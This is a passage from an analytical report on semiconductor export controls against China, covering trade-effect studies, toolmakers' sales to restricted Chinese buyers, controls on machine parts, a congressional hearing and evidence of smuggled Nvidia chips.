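How well the comparison isolates the effect of the controls depends on how similar the uncontrolled goods are to the controlled ones. The equipment codes include vacuum pumps, fans, filters and printing machinery, and the comparison also uses wafers and some chips. A boom in chip factories would raise imports of lithography machines much more than imports of fans, which factories of every kind use.

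In a footnote, Bonnet and colleagues report a partial correction that allows Chinese demand to change separately each month for every four-digit group of products, such as heading 8486 for chipmaking machines. This lowers the coefficient from 0.508 to 0.313, and the estimated increase from 66 to 37 per cent. On the same starting value, the increase would be about $6.4 billion a year instead of $11.45 billion. The result is still statistically significant, but even this rough correction removes almost half of the increase and a finer one might remove more, so the estimate deserves more prominence.

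Another of their checks compares the controlled goods with all traded products, and gives an increase of 76 per cent. The result therefore doesn't depend on the choice of 32 codes, but the check doesn't account for Chinese demand for chip tools, because most of the added products have nothing to do with chips.

Bonnet and colleagues also looked for goods travelling to China through Southeast Asia. Other countries' exports of the controlled types of tools to the ten members of ASEAN, the regional bloc, rose by 21 per cent in one version of the test and 36 per cent in another. American exports to the region did not change significantly. They mention re-routing to China as a possible explanation, in which case the true effect on China would be larger than 66 per cent. But companies were also building chip factories in Southeast Asia. If the method shows an "effect" there simply because the region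 is buying more tools, its estimate for China could be wrong for the same reason.

American sales give some idea of how much of the increase was due to demand, because an equal rise in Chinese demand for every country's tools should have raised American exports too. By these estimates, other countries' sales grew by a factor of 1.662 and American sales by a factor of 1.19, so the other countries gained about 40 per cent relative to the United States (1.662 ÷ 1.19 = 1.40). This supports the view that American toolmakers lost ground, although different countries sell different machines, and demand may have grown faster for some than for others.

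It also shows that replacing lost American sales can't account for the increase. American tool sales did not fall significantly, so other countries had few lost sales to replace, except those the United States would have gained without the controls. China was buying more tools in total. The Dutch case is clearer still, because lithography machines made up 99 per cent of the chipmaking tools China imported from the Netherlands in 2022, and no American company makes comparable machines. Chinese factories may have bought the machines sooner because of the controls, but the machines weren't substitutes for American etching or deposition tools. Japan's 65 per cent increase is more plausible evidence of replacement, since Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron compete directly with American ones.

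### One code, many machines

When one customs code covers both controlled and uncontrolled models, an estimate of a control's effect can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Suppose controlled models make up 10 per cent of China's imports under a code, and a control stops all of them. Imports fall from 100 to 90. If Chinese factories then spend 20 per cent more on the uncontrolled models, imports rise to 108. A study would find that trade grew by 8 per cent, even though the control worked as intended.

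Something similar may have happened with Japan's own controls. In *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi studied the July 2023 rules, which cover 22 types of chipmaking equipment and one type of inspection equipment. They compared exports to China with exports to 42 countries still covered by a simpler, general licence. After the controls began, tool exports to China were about 75 per cent higher than expected from this comparison.

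The increase probably came from Chinese factories buying unrestricted machines, which Japan's export statistics record under the same code as restricted ones, even at nine digits. The licence requirement is unlikely to have raised Japanese companies' sales of the restricted machines. In the extreme case of inspection equipment, Japanese exports under the code roughly doubled relative to the comparison, even though the only restricted type checks masks for EUV lithography and China can't buy EUV machines.

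The results differ sharply among the ten codes that Chinese import statistics use for chipmaking tools. Imports from Japan fell by about 65 per cent for one type of deposition machine but rose fivefold for one type of lithography machine. Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that the lithography machines were older models outside the controls, which Chinese companies may use to make power chips for electric cars. They conclude that the controls had a limited direct effect on total trade, although they can't say how much trade in the restricted models fell.

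The 66 per cent figure has the same problem. Much of the increase could be in tools that no government was trying to stop. Such sales may still help China make more chips, but they aren't evidence that foreign suppliers undermined the US controls. Conversely, VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, warns that studies finding no significant fall in trade could have missed one, because even ten-digit American codes may be too broad to show the effect of a narrow control.

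### A study with different results

Hayakawa's study of the US controls reaches nearly opposite conclusions about several countries. He used data on exports of 672 types of machinery and electrical goods from 36 countries to 190 destinations between January 2018 and September 2023. Because he compares suppliers with one another, he can remove the effect of monthly changes in Chinese demand for each product, which Bonnet and colleagues could not do.

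| Exports to China | Bonnet and colleagues | Hayakawa, after October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| US chips | −22% | −64% (processors) |
| US tools | No significant change | −63% |
| EU or Dutch tools | +139% (EU) | −61% (Netherlands, without the 2023 rush) |
| Japanese tools | +65% | No significant change |
| Taiwanese chips | −26% | No significant change (main chip category) |
| South Korean chips | No significant change | −31% (memory) |

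The results for American tools conflict less than they appear to, because Hayakawa's 63 per cent is a fall relative to other suppliers, not a fall in the amount sold. If American sales stayed level while other countries' sales doubled, his method would show American sales falling by half. He acknowledges that growth elsewhere can exaggerate the American decline. In the other study, American tool sales also fell relative to foreign ones, but by much less.

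Hayakawa's method also can't show whether the controls prompted China to buy more tools from all suppliers, because it treats such an increase as ordinary demand and removes it. Bonnet and colleagues, conversely, may count ordinary demand as an effect of the controls. It would be a mistake to treat one result as correct and the other as an error.

Differences in dates and methods also matter. Hayakawa uses logarithms, which give small trade flows more influence. His data end in September 2023, before the large tool imports of late 2023 and 2024, and include only six months of Dutch exports between the US controls and the spring rush. ASML ships a small number of expensive machines, so a few delayed deliveries could have had a large effect on the figures for those months.

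One of Hayakawa's results casts some doubt on his estimates for American chips. Exports of amplifier chips to China fell by about a third after October 2022, although advanced AI chips were the main target of the controls. American suppliers may have withdrawn from China more broadly than the rules required, or the estimates may partly reflect some other change in the chip trade.

Hayakawa also looked at accelerator cards, which the other study leaves out. Taiwan's exports to China under code 8473.30 rose by about 26 per cent after the US restricted Nvidia's best chips in August 2022. He thinks the increase came from Nvidia's A800 and H800, which were still legal at the time. The result is only weakly significant, and the code covers more than accelerators, but it fits the pattern of buyers moving to the best product still available.

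### Evidence from individual companies

Country totals can't show whether a Chinese company on the Entity List lost its suppliers. Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura, whose work Hayakawa summarises, looked for indirect evidence in Japanese exports. After the US tightened its foreign direct product rule against Huawei in August 2020, Japan's exports to China of advanced products used to make smartphones fell significantly. But after BIS listed SMIC that December, Japanese exports of chipmaking inputs rose, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

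Two later studies used data on individual Japanese firms. Hayakawa and Ito found that Huawei's major Japanese suppliers reduced their exports to China in 2020 compared with other firms in the same industries. According to VoxEU, there were 17 of these suppliers, and their loss was collateral damage because they didn't make the cutting-edge chips that the rule covered.

*The impact of US export controls on firms' export behavior* (Jinji, Ito and Matsuura, 2025) uses Japanese customs data to identify sales to Chinese companies that BIS had listed by the end of 2022. Exports to those companies fell significantly, but the affected Japanese firms sold more to unlisted Chinese companies. A study of total exports to China could miss both changes because they partly cancel out. Whether the controls worked depends largely on whether the unlisted companies used the goods themselves or passed them on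 to listed ones.

American suppliers seem to have reacted differently. In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues used a database of which companies supply which others. They compared American firms that had a newly restricted Chinese customer with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China. The comparison ran from three years before the restriction to three years after. They included the Entity List and two other BIS lists, so their results cover many kinds of technology besides chips.

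The affected firms cut ties with their restricted customers, as the US government intended, but they also ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with unrestricted Chinese customers than the comparison predicted. They formed about 40 per cent fewer new relationships in China. The paper gives this decline as 60 to 68 per cent, apparently because it converted negative coefficients into percentages incorrectly. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that American suppliers feared further controls, or feared that an unrestricted customer would resell their products to a restricted one.

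These firms did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss. Their revenues fell by about 8 per cent, and their share prices fell by an average of 2.5 per cent in the 20 days after a restriction. Crosignani and colleagues put the total loss in market value at $130 billion.

The Chinese companies adjusted more easily. They lost American suppliers but gained Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. The revenues of existing suppliers in allied countries, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU, rose by 14 to 17 per cent after one of their Chinese customers went on a list. This is in one respect better evidence of backfilling than the national totals, because it concerns companies known to supply the restricted buyers. But the figures cover each company's revenue from all its customers, so they don't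 show how much came from the listed ones. Suppliers' own regional sales records can narrow that down.

The database is also limited by its sources, which include public filings, press releases and news reports. A company with a restricted customer has an obvious reason to stop publicizing the relationship, so some ties that seem to have ended may only have become less visible.

CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, one of Crosignani's co-authors, accepts that controls cost American companies sales. It argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more, and that the greater danger is foreign firms supplying China with what American firms cannot. On this view, the remedy is to bring allies into the controls. Revenue fell at affected American suppliers and grew at allied ones, which supports the concern about competitors. But the revenue figures don't show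 that the allied firms sold China the same technology. Showing that would require records of the products sold.

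## Toolmakers' sales records and the trade in machine parts

Toolmakers know which customer bought which machine, while customs statistics record neither. They normally keep this information private, but in 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives obtained some of it from the five largest: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published that October, Chinese customers paid the five companies $38 billion in 2024 for machines and services. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.)

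Chinese toolmakers also buy lasers, pumps and other parts abroad to build their own machines. There is much less evidence on this trade, and it is also much less controlled.

### How the inquiry worked

The inquiry took 11 months and depended on the companies' cooperation. In February 2025 the committee's leaders publicly criticised Lam for failing to disclose information about its sales to China (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research*, 2025). By October the committee said all five companies had cooperated. Staff showed each company a summary of the findings about it and made some changes in response. They assumed the companies' figures were accurate and did not look for illegal sales. The committee accuses no company of breaking the law.

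The $38 billion total was the least surprising result, because toolmakers already tell investors how much of their revenue comes from China. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) gives China's share of 2024 revenue as 44 per cent for Tokyo Electron, 36 per cent for both ASML and Applied Materials, and 39 per cent for the five companies together. The committee's data also named the Chinese customers, which the toolmakers' published accounts don't do.

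Sales to China had grown by 66 per cent since 2022, when they were about $23 billion. (This figure is unrelated to Bonnet and colleagues' estimate, also 66 per cent, for the effect of US controls on other countries' tool exports.) Some toolmakers told the committee that customers in other countries cut their spending in 2023, and that they filled the gap by shipping machines to China from a backlog of orders dating from 2021 and 2022. If they are right, part of the growth reflects the timing of deliveries rather than a sudden rush to buy.

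### State-owned and restricted buyers

State-owned companies accounted for 69 per cent of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, or about $26 billion. The committee counted a company as state-owned if the Chinese government ultimately held at least 50.1 per cent of it. State ownership shows who finances the purchases, but it is a poor guide to what the machines are for, because the state owns most of the country's chip industry, including factories that make ordinary chips.

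The committee called a buyer "restricted" if it or a known affiliate was on any of three US lists: the Entity List; a Treasury Department list that limits American investment; and a Defense Department list of companies with military ties. Only the Entity List restricts exports, so a sale to a restricted buyer did not necessarily need a licence. Five restricted companies were among the top 30 Chinese customers of every toolmaker: SMIC's Beijing company, the memory maker YMTC, and three firms that the committee links to Huawei (SwaySure, PST and SiEn). BIS did not add those three to the Entity List until December 2024, after most of the sales.

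The results therefore depend heavily on which date one uses for the lists. These are the shares of worldwide revenue that came from restricted Chinese buyers in 2024:

| Buyers counted as restricted | Lam and KLA | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| Those on a list at the time of the sale | 2% | 9% |
| Those on a list by February 2025 | 20% | 19% |

By the first measure, the foreign companies depended on restricted buyers far more than the American ones did. By the second, there was almost no difference. American rules kept Lam and KLA away from most companies that were already on a list, but the two firms were selling heavily to companies that the US government was about to add. (The table leaves out Applied Materials, which used an earlier version of the lists and didn't count affiliates.)

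Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to buyers already on a list fell by 56 per cent, to $786 million. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to such buyers more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that restricted buyers' share of the two companies' revenue from China grew by 50 per cent. If sales to these buyers tripled while their share rose by half, total sales to China must have doubled (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2), so general growth in sales to China contributed more to the tripling than a shift towards restricted buyers did. McGuire told Congress that the two companies' total revenue from China grew by only 50 per cent, but he appears to have misread the committee's finding.

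Changes to the lists may explain some of that shift. BIS listed YMTC in December 2022, so any machines ASML delivered to YMTC count as restricted sales only after that date. ASML's restricted sales could therefore have grown even if its customers had stayed the same. But new listings would have raised the American toolmakers' figures too, and those fell. The contrast between American and foreign toolmakers is therefore better evidence that US controls affected sales than the tripling alone is.

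These figures also give a rough idea of how much backfilling there was. The American companies' sales to listed buyers fell by about $1 billion. ASML's lithography machines have no American equivalent, so of the two foreign companies, only Tokyo Electron could have replaced much of those lost sales. Even if all of its $1.23 billion in sales to listed buyers replaced American machines, that was only about 3 per cent of what China spent with the five toolmakers. Smaller Japanese suppliers may also have replaced some sales, but the committee did not collect their records.

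Lam's records suggest that Chinese buyers found another way around the Entity List. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies already on a list fell by $900 million, while those to all companies that were on a list by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. If the later list included everyone on the earlier ones, Lam's sales to companies not yet listed grew by about $2.9 billion in a year. The committee thinks newer companies were taking over from listed ones. The sales records don't show whether the machines stayed with the buyer, though, so the newer companies may simply have been building new factories. Jinji and colleagues found a similar shift towards unlisted customers among Japanese exporters.

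Listed companies could still buy some American tools under licence. One toolmaker made 196 applications to sell to SMIC or its restricted affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. It approved 39 of another toolmaker's 66 applications. The data don't show which tools these were, but the committee thinks they were very likely not advanced. SMIC's listing had always allowed for such sales, because BIS had promised to consider most equipment case by case.

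### Lithography machines by model

ASML's records were the most detailed. The company sells both "dry" and immersion deep-ultraviolet machines. Immersion machines have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer patterns than the older dry machines. China's share of the machines ASML sold rose quickly for both types.

| Share of ASML's machines sold to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
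|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

McGuire puts China's purchases at 90 immersion machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. If those 90 machines were 70 per cent of all sales, the total was about 129 and other countries bought 39. The same calculation for 2022 gives between 43 and 57 machines for other countries. China's share therefore rose partly because other countries bought fewer machines, which fits the toolmakers' account, but China's purchases rose by much more than theirs fell.

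In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports to China of ASML's three best immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. The control worked for the restricted models. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero in 2024, while orders for the next best model, the older NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. The 1980i can make 28-nanometre chips for ordinary products and, less efficiently, 7-nanometre chips.

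Hayakawa and colleagues had only customs data, so they could suggest but not show that Chinese factories were buying unrestricted Japanese models. ASML's order book shows whether Chinese factories were buying unrestricted Dutch models.

### What the sales records leave out

Sales records show where a machine first went, but not what its owner makes with it. The committee and McGuire suspect that factories that bought the 1980i to make older chips are using it to make advanced ones, or passing it on to factories that do. Neither says how many machines have been diverted this way. Finding out would require inspections or location tracking, and the committee recommends both.

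The records also cover only part of the market. The five toolmakers had combined revenue of $97.5 billion in 2024, when the world market for chipmaking equipment was worth $117.1 billion. McGuire cites a market share of 80 to 85 per cent, based on these figures. That is probably a little high, because the companies' revenue includes maintenance as well as machines. The records leave out Canon and Nikon, which also make lithography machines, and every Chinese toolmaker.

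Combining the companies' figures made them less precise. The companies' financial years end at different times, so "2024" covers a different 12 months for each, and the committee converted euros and yen into dollars at one fixed rate for all years. One of the committee's footnotes also seems to swap the two definitions of a restricted buyer, since it contradicts the main text on whether American sales fell. Most of the underlying documents remain private, so outsiders can't check which is correct.

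The records end in early 2025, too soon to show how companies responded to the controls of December 2024. ASML and Tokyo Electron sold less to restricted buyers in the first months of 2025, but the committee could not tell whether this was a lasting change, a brief adjustment or a delay in deliveries. McGuire cites the committee's passage on this as a sign that the new extraterritorial rules had made American toolmakers slow their sales. However, the passage is mostly about ASML and Tokyo Electron, whose exports from their home countries are exempt from those rules.

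### Buying parts instead of tools

A country that can't buy a tool can try to buy the parts and build the tool itself. Toolmakers outside China also rely on bought parts, often getting half or more of their components from other companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. ASML buys all its lenses and mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that without Zeiss it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business.

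Dean Ball (2025), a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, warned Congress in *Export Control Loopholes* that many specialised components are not controlled, including some used in EUV machines. He argued that Chinese companies could use them to rebuild advanced equipment. Spare parts can also keep imported machines running, and Chinese engineers can disassemble the parts to learn how to copy them.

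China's best-known attempt to replace foreign tools is SiCarrier, a toolmaker that belongs to Shenzhen's city government and works closely with Huawei. Companies linked to it make etching tools, optical machinery and photoresists. One of them, Yuliangsheng, has reportedly built a prototype deep-ultraviolet machine, which SMIC was testing in 2025. SiCarrier sought $2.8 billion from investors that year. The part of the Shenzhen government that owns SiCarrier also owns SwaySure and PST, so those companies can try out SiCarrier's machines next to the foreign ones it aims to replace.

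Access to parts is not enough to build a lithography machine. McGuire says that an EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and that even a deep-ultraviolet machine must stay aligned to within a few nanometres while the wafer moves at high speed. CSIS notes that until October 2022 foreign companies could generally sell critical components and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers. Three years later, China still had no commercially viable immersion lithography machine. Access to parts is likely to help more with etching, deposition and cleaning tools, where Chinese companies already have products to improve.

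The trade in parts is harder to measure than the trade in tools. The committee asked toolmakers for their sales but didn't ask their suppliers, so it has no figures for how many foreign lasers or pumps Chinese toolmakers bought. Customs statistics have a code for parts of chipmaking machines, 8486.90, but a vacuum pump is normally recorded under the code for pumps, along with pumps for laboratories and food factories. The case for controlling parts therefore rests mostly on what the rules allow and how tools are built, and much less on recorded shipments.

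### Which parts the rules cover

According to McGuire's account from November 2025, American controls on tools and parts overlap, and the Dutch and Japanese controls match only some of them.

| Exports to China | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools needed only for advanced chips | Licence needed for any buyer | Similar rule |
| Parts specially designed for those tools | Licence needed for any buyer | Similar rule |
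| Tools used for both advanced and older chips | Licence needed for advanced factories | Licence needed for certain tools and factories |
| Other parts for Chinese toolmakers | Licence needed if the toolmaker is on the Entity List | No restriction |
| Maintenance at advanced factories | Licence needed | Mostly unrestricted |

The country-wide controls cover more than three dozen types of tool, under ECCNs 3B001 and 3B002, along with sophisticated components "specially designed" for them. Under US export rules, a part generally doesn't count as specially designed if an equivalent one is also used in uncontrolled products. For example, a mirror made for a controlled lithography machine would normally need a licence, while a standard vacuum pump would not.

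ECCNs 3B993 and 3B994 cover tools that factories need to make both advanced and older chips, such as etching, deposition and cleaning machines and the NXT:1980i lithography machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts these tools only for particular factories, because restricting them for all of China would also have hurt the production of ordinary chips. In its December 2024 rule, BIS said it had designed the controls to avoid a significant effect on global commercial supply chains, and acknowledged that such targeted controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

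The Entity List covers the standard parts that the "specially designed" test misses. BIS has listed most Chinese toolmakers, including SiCarrier in December 2024, and American companies need a licence to sell them even an ordinary pump. But the list's effectiveness depends on how well BIS knows which companies are connected, because an unlisted affiliate can buy the pump, at least while the rule on affiliates remains suspended.

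BIS also added two foreign direct product rules in December 2024. The "SME FDPR" extends the country-wide tool controls to machines made abroad. The "Footnote 5 FDPR" applies to tools going to companies marked with that footnote on the Entity List, mostly advanced factories. Both rules cover foreign machines that contain a chip made with American technology. Nearly every modern tool contains such a chip, so a foreign toolmaker would find it very hard to avoid the rules by redesigning its machines.

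McGuire says BIS wrote these rules after learning that toolmakers were selling to listed factories through overseas subsidiaries. The rules apply to machines made in places such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, but exempt 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The Biden administration left those countries out while it tried to persuade their governments to match the American controls.

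Suppose a listed Chinese toolmaker wants a vacuum pump for a new etching machine. An American supplier needs a licence to sell it the pump, but a Japanese supplier needs one only if the pump is specially designed for a controlled tool. McGuire says Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of such subsystems, and that toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from competing suppliers. If the toolmaker can use a Japanese pump, the American company loses a sale and the control barely delays the Chinese machine. The control is more effective when only American companies make the part, but the government doesn't have a complete list of those parts. The committee wanted BIS to ask the industry for one in confidence and to update it every year.

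The same gap exists for maintenance. American engineers had to stop working at advanced Chinese factories in 2022, but McGuire says allied companies still have staff on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for US licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw, but ASML could still send most items from the Netherlands without asking BIS.

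The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addresses the parts gap by recommending export controls on advanced subsystems of chipmaking tools, as Representative Bill Huizenga noted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2025). As of April 2026, however, the administration had held back on significant new restrictions, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026).

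Members of Congress have continued to push for such controls. In February 2026, a bipartisan group asked the administration to seek country-wide controls from allies on all tools and subcomponents "that China cannot produce indigenously", India Weekly reported. According to a report posted on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, the group suggested in its letter that the United States could ban American parts from critical tools bound for China if the allies missed a deadline. ASML would be exposed to such a ban because some of its light sources come from California. The MATCH Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, is also meant to keep American and allied parts from Chinese toolmakers.

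### The November 2025 hearing

On 20 November 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on loopholes in the controls on tools and their subcomponents. The three witnesses agreed that the United States needed its allies but differed on how hard to push them.

McGuire wanted to suspend the exemption for all 33 countries at once and restore it for each country that matched the American controls. He also proposed applying the Footnote 5 rule to every Chinese toolmaker, which would cut them off from parts from allied countries, and restricting exports of tools in ECCNs 3B993 and 3B994 to all of China. He argued that country-wide controls are easier to enforce because they leave fewer opportunities for diversion inside the country. This argument is strong for tools, since an inspector at the border doesn't need to know which Chinese factory will use a machine, but weaker for standard parts, which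 have many uses outside the chip industry.

Ball wanted to try diplomacy first and use the foreign direct product rule only if talks failed in the near term. He called the existing policy "the worst of both worlds" because American companies lose sales while Japanese competitors supply similar tools. The committee's records support this claim for sales to companies already on a list. They don't show American toolmakers losing the Chinese market as a whole, since the three toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of tools there in 2024.

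Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who ran export controls at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, was more cautious. He urged Congress to define loopholes precisely and to consider the harm to American industry, according to Citizen Portal's *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing. The Star's *‘Close the loopholes’* (2025) reports that he also called for more staff at BIS and said that only two American officers abroad dealt specifically with export controls on China. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reports that he wanted the agency to hire technical experts and Mandarin speakers.

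McGuire and Wolf both cite the controls imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. McGuire sees them as a precedent for applying American rules to everyone and then exempting countries that adopt equivalent ones. Wolf (2023), in *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, stressed that a coalition of 38 countries was far more effective than American extraterritorial rules would have been alone. The Russian precedent may not apply to China. Japan and the Netherlands wanted to punish Russia and had little chip-tool business there to lose, whereas China provided 44 per cent of Tokyo Electron's revenue.

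The timing was also difficult because the Trump administration had just agreed to a truce with China that included suspending the affiliates rule. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, warned that other countries might see new controls as a return to the trade war rather than a security measure.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitutes

Some people at CSIS also think that controls create Chinese competitors. A November 2024 CSIS paper, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), describes the "design-out" of American tools, in which Chinese factories switch to Chinese machines or to suppliers in other countries because they worry that American suppliers could be cut off at any time. The paper concludes that unilateral American controls have "turbocharged" this effort. Wessner has since cited a March 2026 CSIS paper he co-wrote, which extends the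 argument to allied controls.

*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which CSIS published the same month as the paper on design-out, uses market data to argue the opposite. Its author, Gregory Allen, points out that China set targets for replacing foreign tools in 2015, before the controls. Chinese companies were to supply half the equipment for 90-to-32-nanometre chips by 2020 and make their own immersion lithography machines by 2025. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers was growing very quickly before the main controls, and the growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the controls had caused a boom, one would expect growth to have sped up.

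The spending data leave out some important companies, including Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries and Shanghai Microelectronics, China's main lithography company. Huawei had a particularly strong reason to invest in tools after the United States cut off its chip supply, so the missing companies may have responded the most.

CSIS also found that the three large American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. This is good evidence that the controls had not yet shut them out of the Chinese market. It is less useful for predicting sales, because CSIS thinks Chinese factories were buying early to prepare for further controls. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive expected purchases to slow while customers worked through the machines they had. A factory with a large stock of American tools can switch to Chinese ones later, and the loss won't appear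 in the American toolmakers' accounts until it does.

YMTC's case supports parts of both arguments. In 2019 the company and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from its factories, although no significant US controls applied to it at the time. CSIS uses this to show that China's drive for self-sufficiency doesn't depend on actual restrictions. But YMTC feared restrictions because the United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018. Once Chinese companies expect controls, keeping the existing ones narrow may do little to reassure them.

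Toolmakers' executives have been more optimistic about lost sales. In 2022 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China could not build chip factories, other countries would build them instead, with little effect on ASML's plans for 2030. He was trying to reassure investors, though, and Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers as a whole did not make up for the Chinese customers they lost. Toolmakers may do better than the average supplier because the AI boom has led to so much factory building outside China.

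The House Select Committee on the CCP accepts that narrow controls can help Chinese toolmakers and concludes that the controls should be broader. If only a few foreign tools are unavailable, a Chinese factory can buy the rest abroad and help local companies replace the missing ones, one at a time. If all of them are unavailable, Chinese toolmakers have to replace everything at once, with fewer new factories to test their machines in. The risk is that they would also have the whole home market to themselves. Which effect would be larger depends partly on how long existing factories could run without foreign parts and maintenance, and therefore on whether US allies joined the controls.

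Market shares don't settle the dispute either. Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market in 2023 range from 9.6 per cent, in CSIS's data, to 15 per cent, from Bernstein Research. These toolmakers had 3.2 per cent of the world market. If they made nearly all their sales at home, the lower estimate implies that China bought a third of the world's chipmaking tools that year, and the higher one about a fifth. A third is more plausible, because China provided 39 per cent of the five big toolmakers' revenue in 2024.

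These shares predate the December 2024 controls and most of the effect of the Dutch ones. Chinese toolmakers' share may well be higher in 2026, but both sides would expect that, since China was subsidising its toolmakers long before the controls. A better test would compare types of tool. The critics would have a stronger case if Chinese toolmakers had gained much more market share in tools that foreign companies can no longer sell to China than in equally complex tools they still can.

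## Shipment records of finished AI chips

The House committee could name the buyers of chipmaking tools because the toolmakers handed over their sales records. Researchers outside government have looked for similar detail about finished AI chips by collecting public documents one at a time. If those documents were complete, analysts could count the accelerators that reached China and would have much less reason to study memory or tools. So far, researchers have used the documents to identify hundreds of smuggled chips, while the most detailed estimate of the total is in the hundreds of thousands.

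### The documents

| Document | What it can identify | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of lading (a carrier's receipt for cargo) | Sender, recipient and goods | Air freight, since the published ones mostly cover ships |
| Customs declaration | Exporter, importer, value and a description of the product | The final buyer |
| Procurement notice | Buyer, seller, chip and price | How the chip entered the country |
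| Company register | Owners, directors and addresses | Any record of trade |
| Court filing | Seller, quantity, price, dates and countries | Cases that nobody detected |

Some countries release individual customs declarations as well as totals, and data companies such as ImportGenius sell them. Each declaration includes a short description in the trader's own words, so a shipment of "computer parts" may turn out to contain Nvidia A100s. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a research group best known for tracking Russian mercenaries, used such data to find six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. One shipment was only eight chips sent from Vietnam to Hong Kong.

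Court filings can be more detailed. The Wire China, a business magazine, describes a case in which Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. Each board holds up to eight GPUs, so the order covered as many as 480. The court documents trace the boards from North Carolina through Singapore to Hong Kong, but identify the buyer only as a company in Shenzhen.

### What C4ADS found

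C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, combined several of these sources in its September report, *Covert Compute*. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) cites, for example, a contract that a state-owned communications institute signed for four A100s. It also cites a notice in which Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal by remote control. The university had not yet awarded a contract, so the notice shows only that it was looking for the chips.

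The signed contracts are good evidence that a particular institution bought a particular chip, but weaker evidence of recent smuggling. Nvidia could legally sell the A100 to China until the autumn of 2022 and the A800 until October 2023, so the chips may have come from a Chinese reseller's old stock.

Newer chips can also come from legal shipments. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan (about $125,000). Nvidia was shipping licensed H200s to other Chinese customers by then, and the university's chips may have come from one of those shipments. The purchase notice doesn't show how the chips got into China, but the Entity List is meant to prevent such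 a purchase whether or not they were imported legally.

Larger collections of notices have the same limits. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records and traced 374 companies involved in the purchases. (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army.) According to Tom's Hardware, about 500 of the records show military units trying to get Nvidia hardware. The records date from 2019 to 2025, so some of those attempts may have come before the controls. Some may also have failed.

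C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 per shipment, roughly the price of one server with eight chips. If the chips cost as much as those the universities bought, the 50 shipments contained about 440 chips.

Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports that C4ADS cites. This figure, the largest in the study, covers everything Megaspeed brought into Southeast Asia, where a cloud company can have a legitimate use for chips. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's ownership and found possible ties to China, which are a reason for suspicion but don't show where the chips went.

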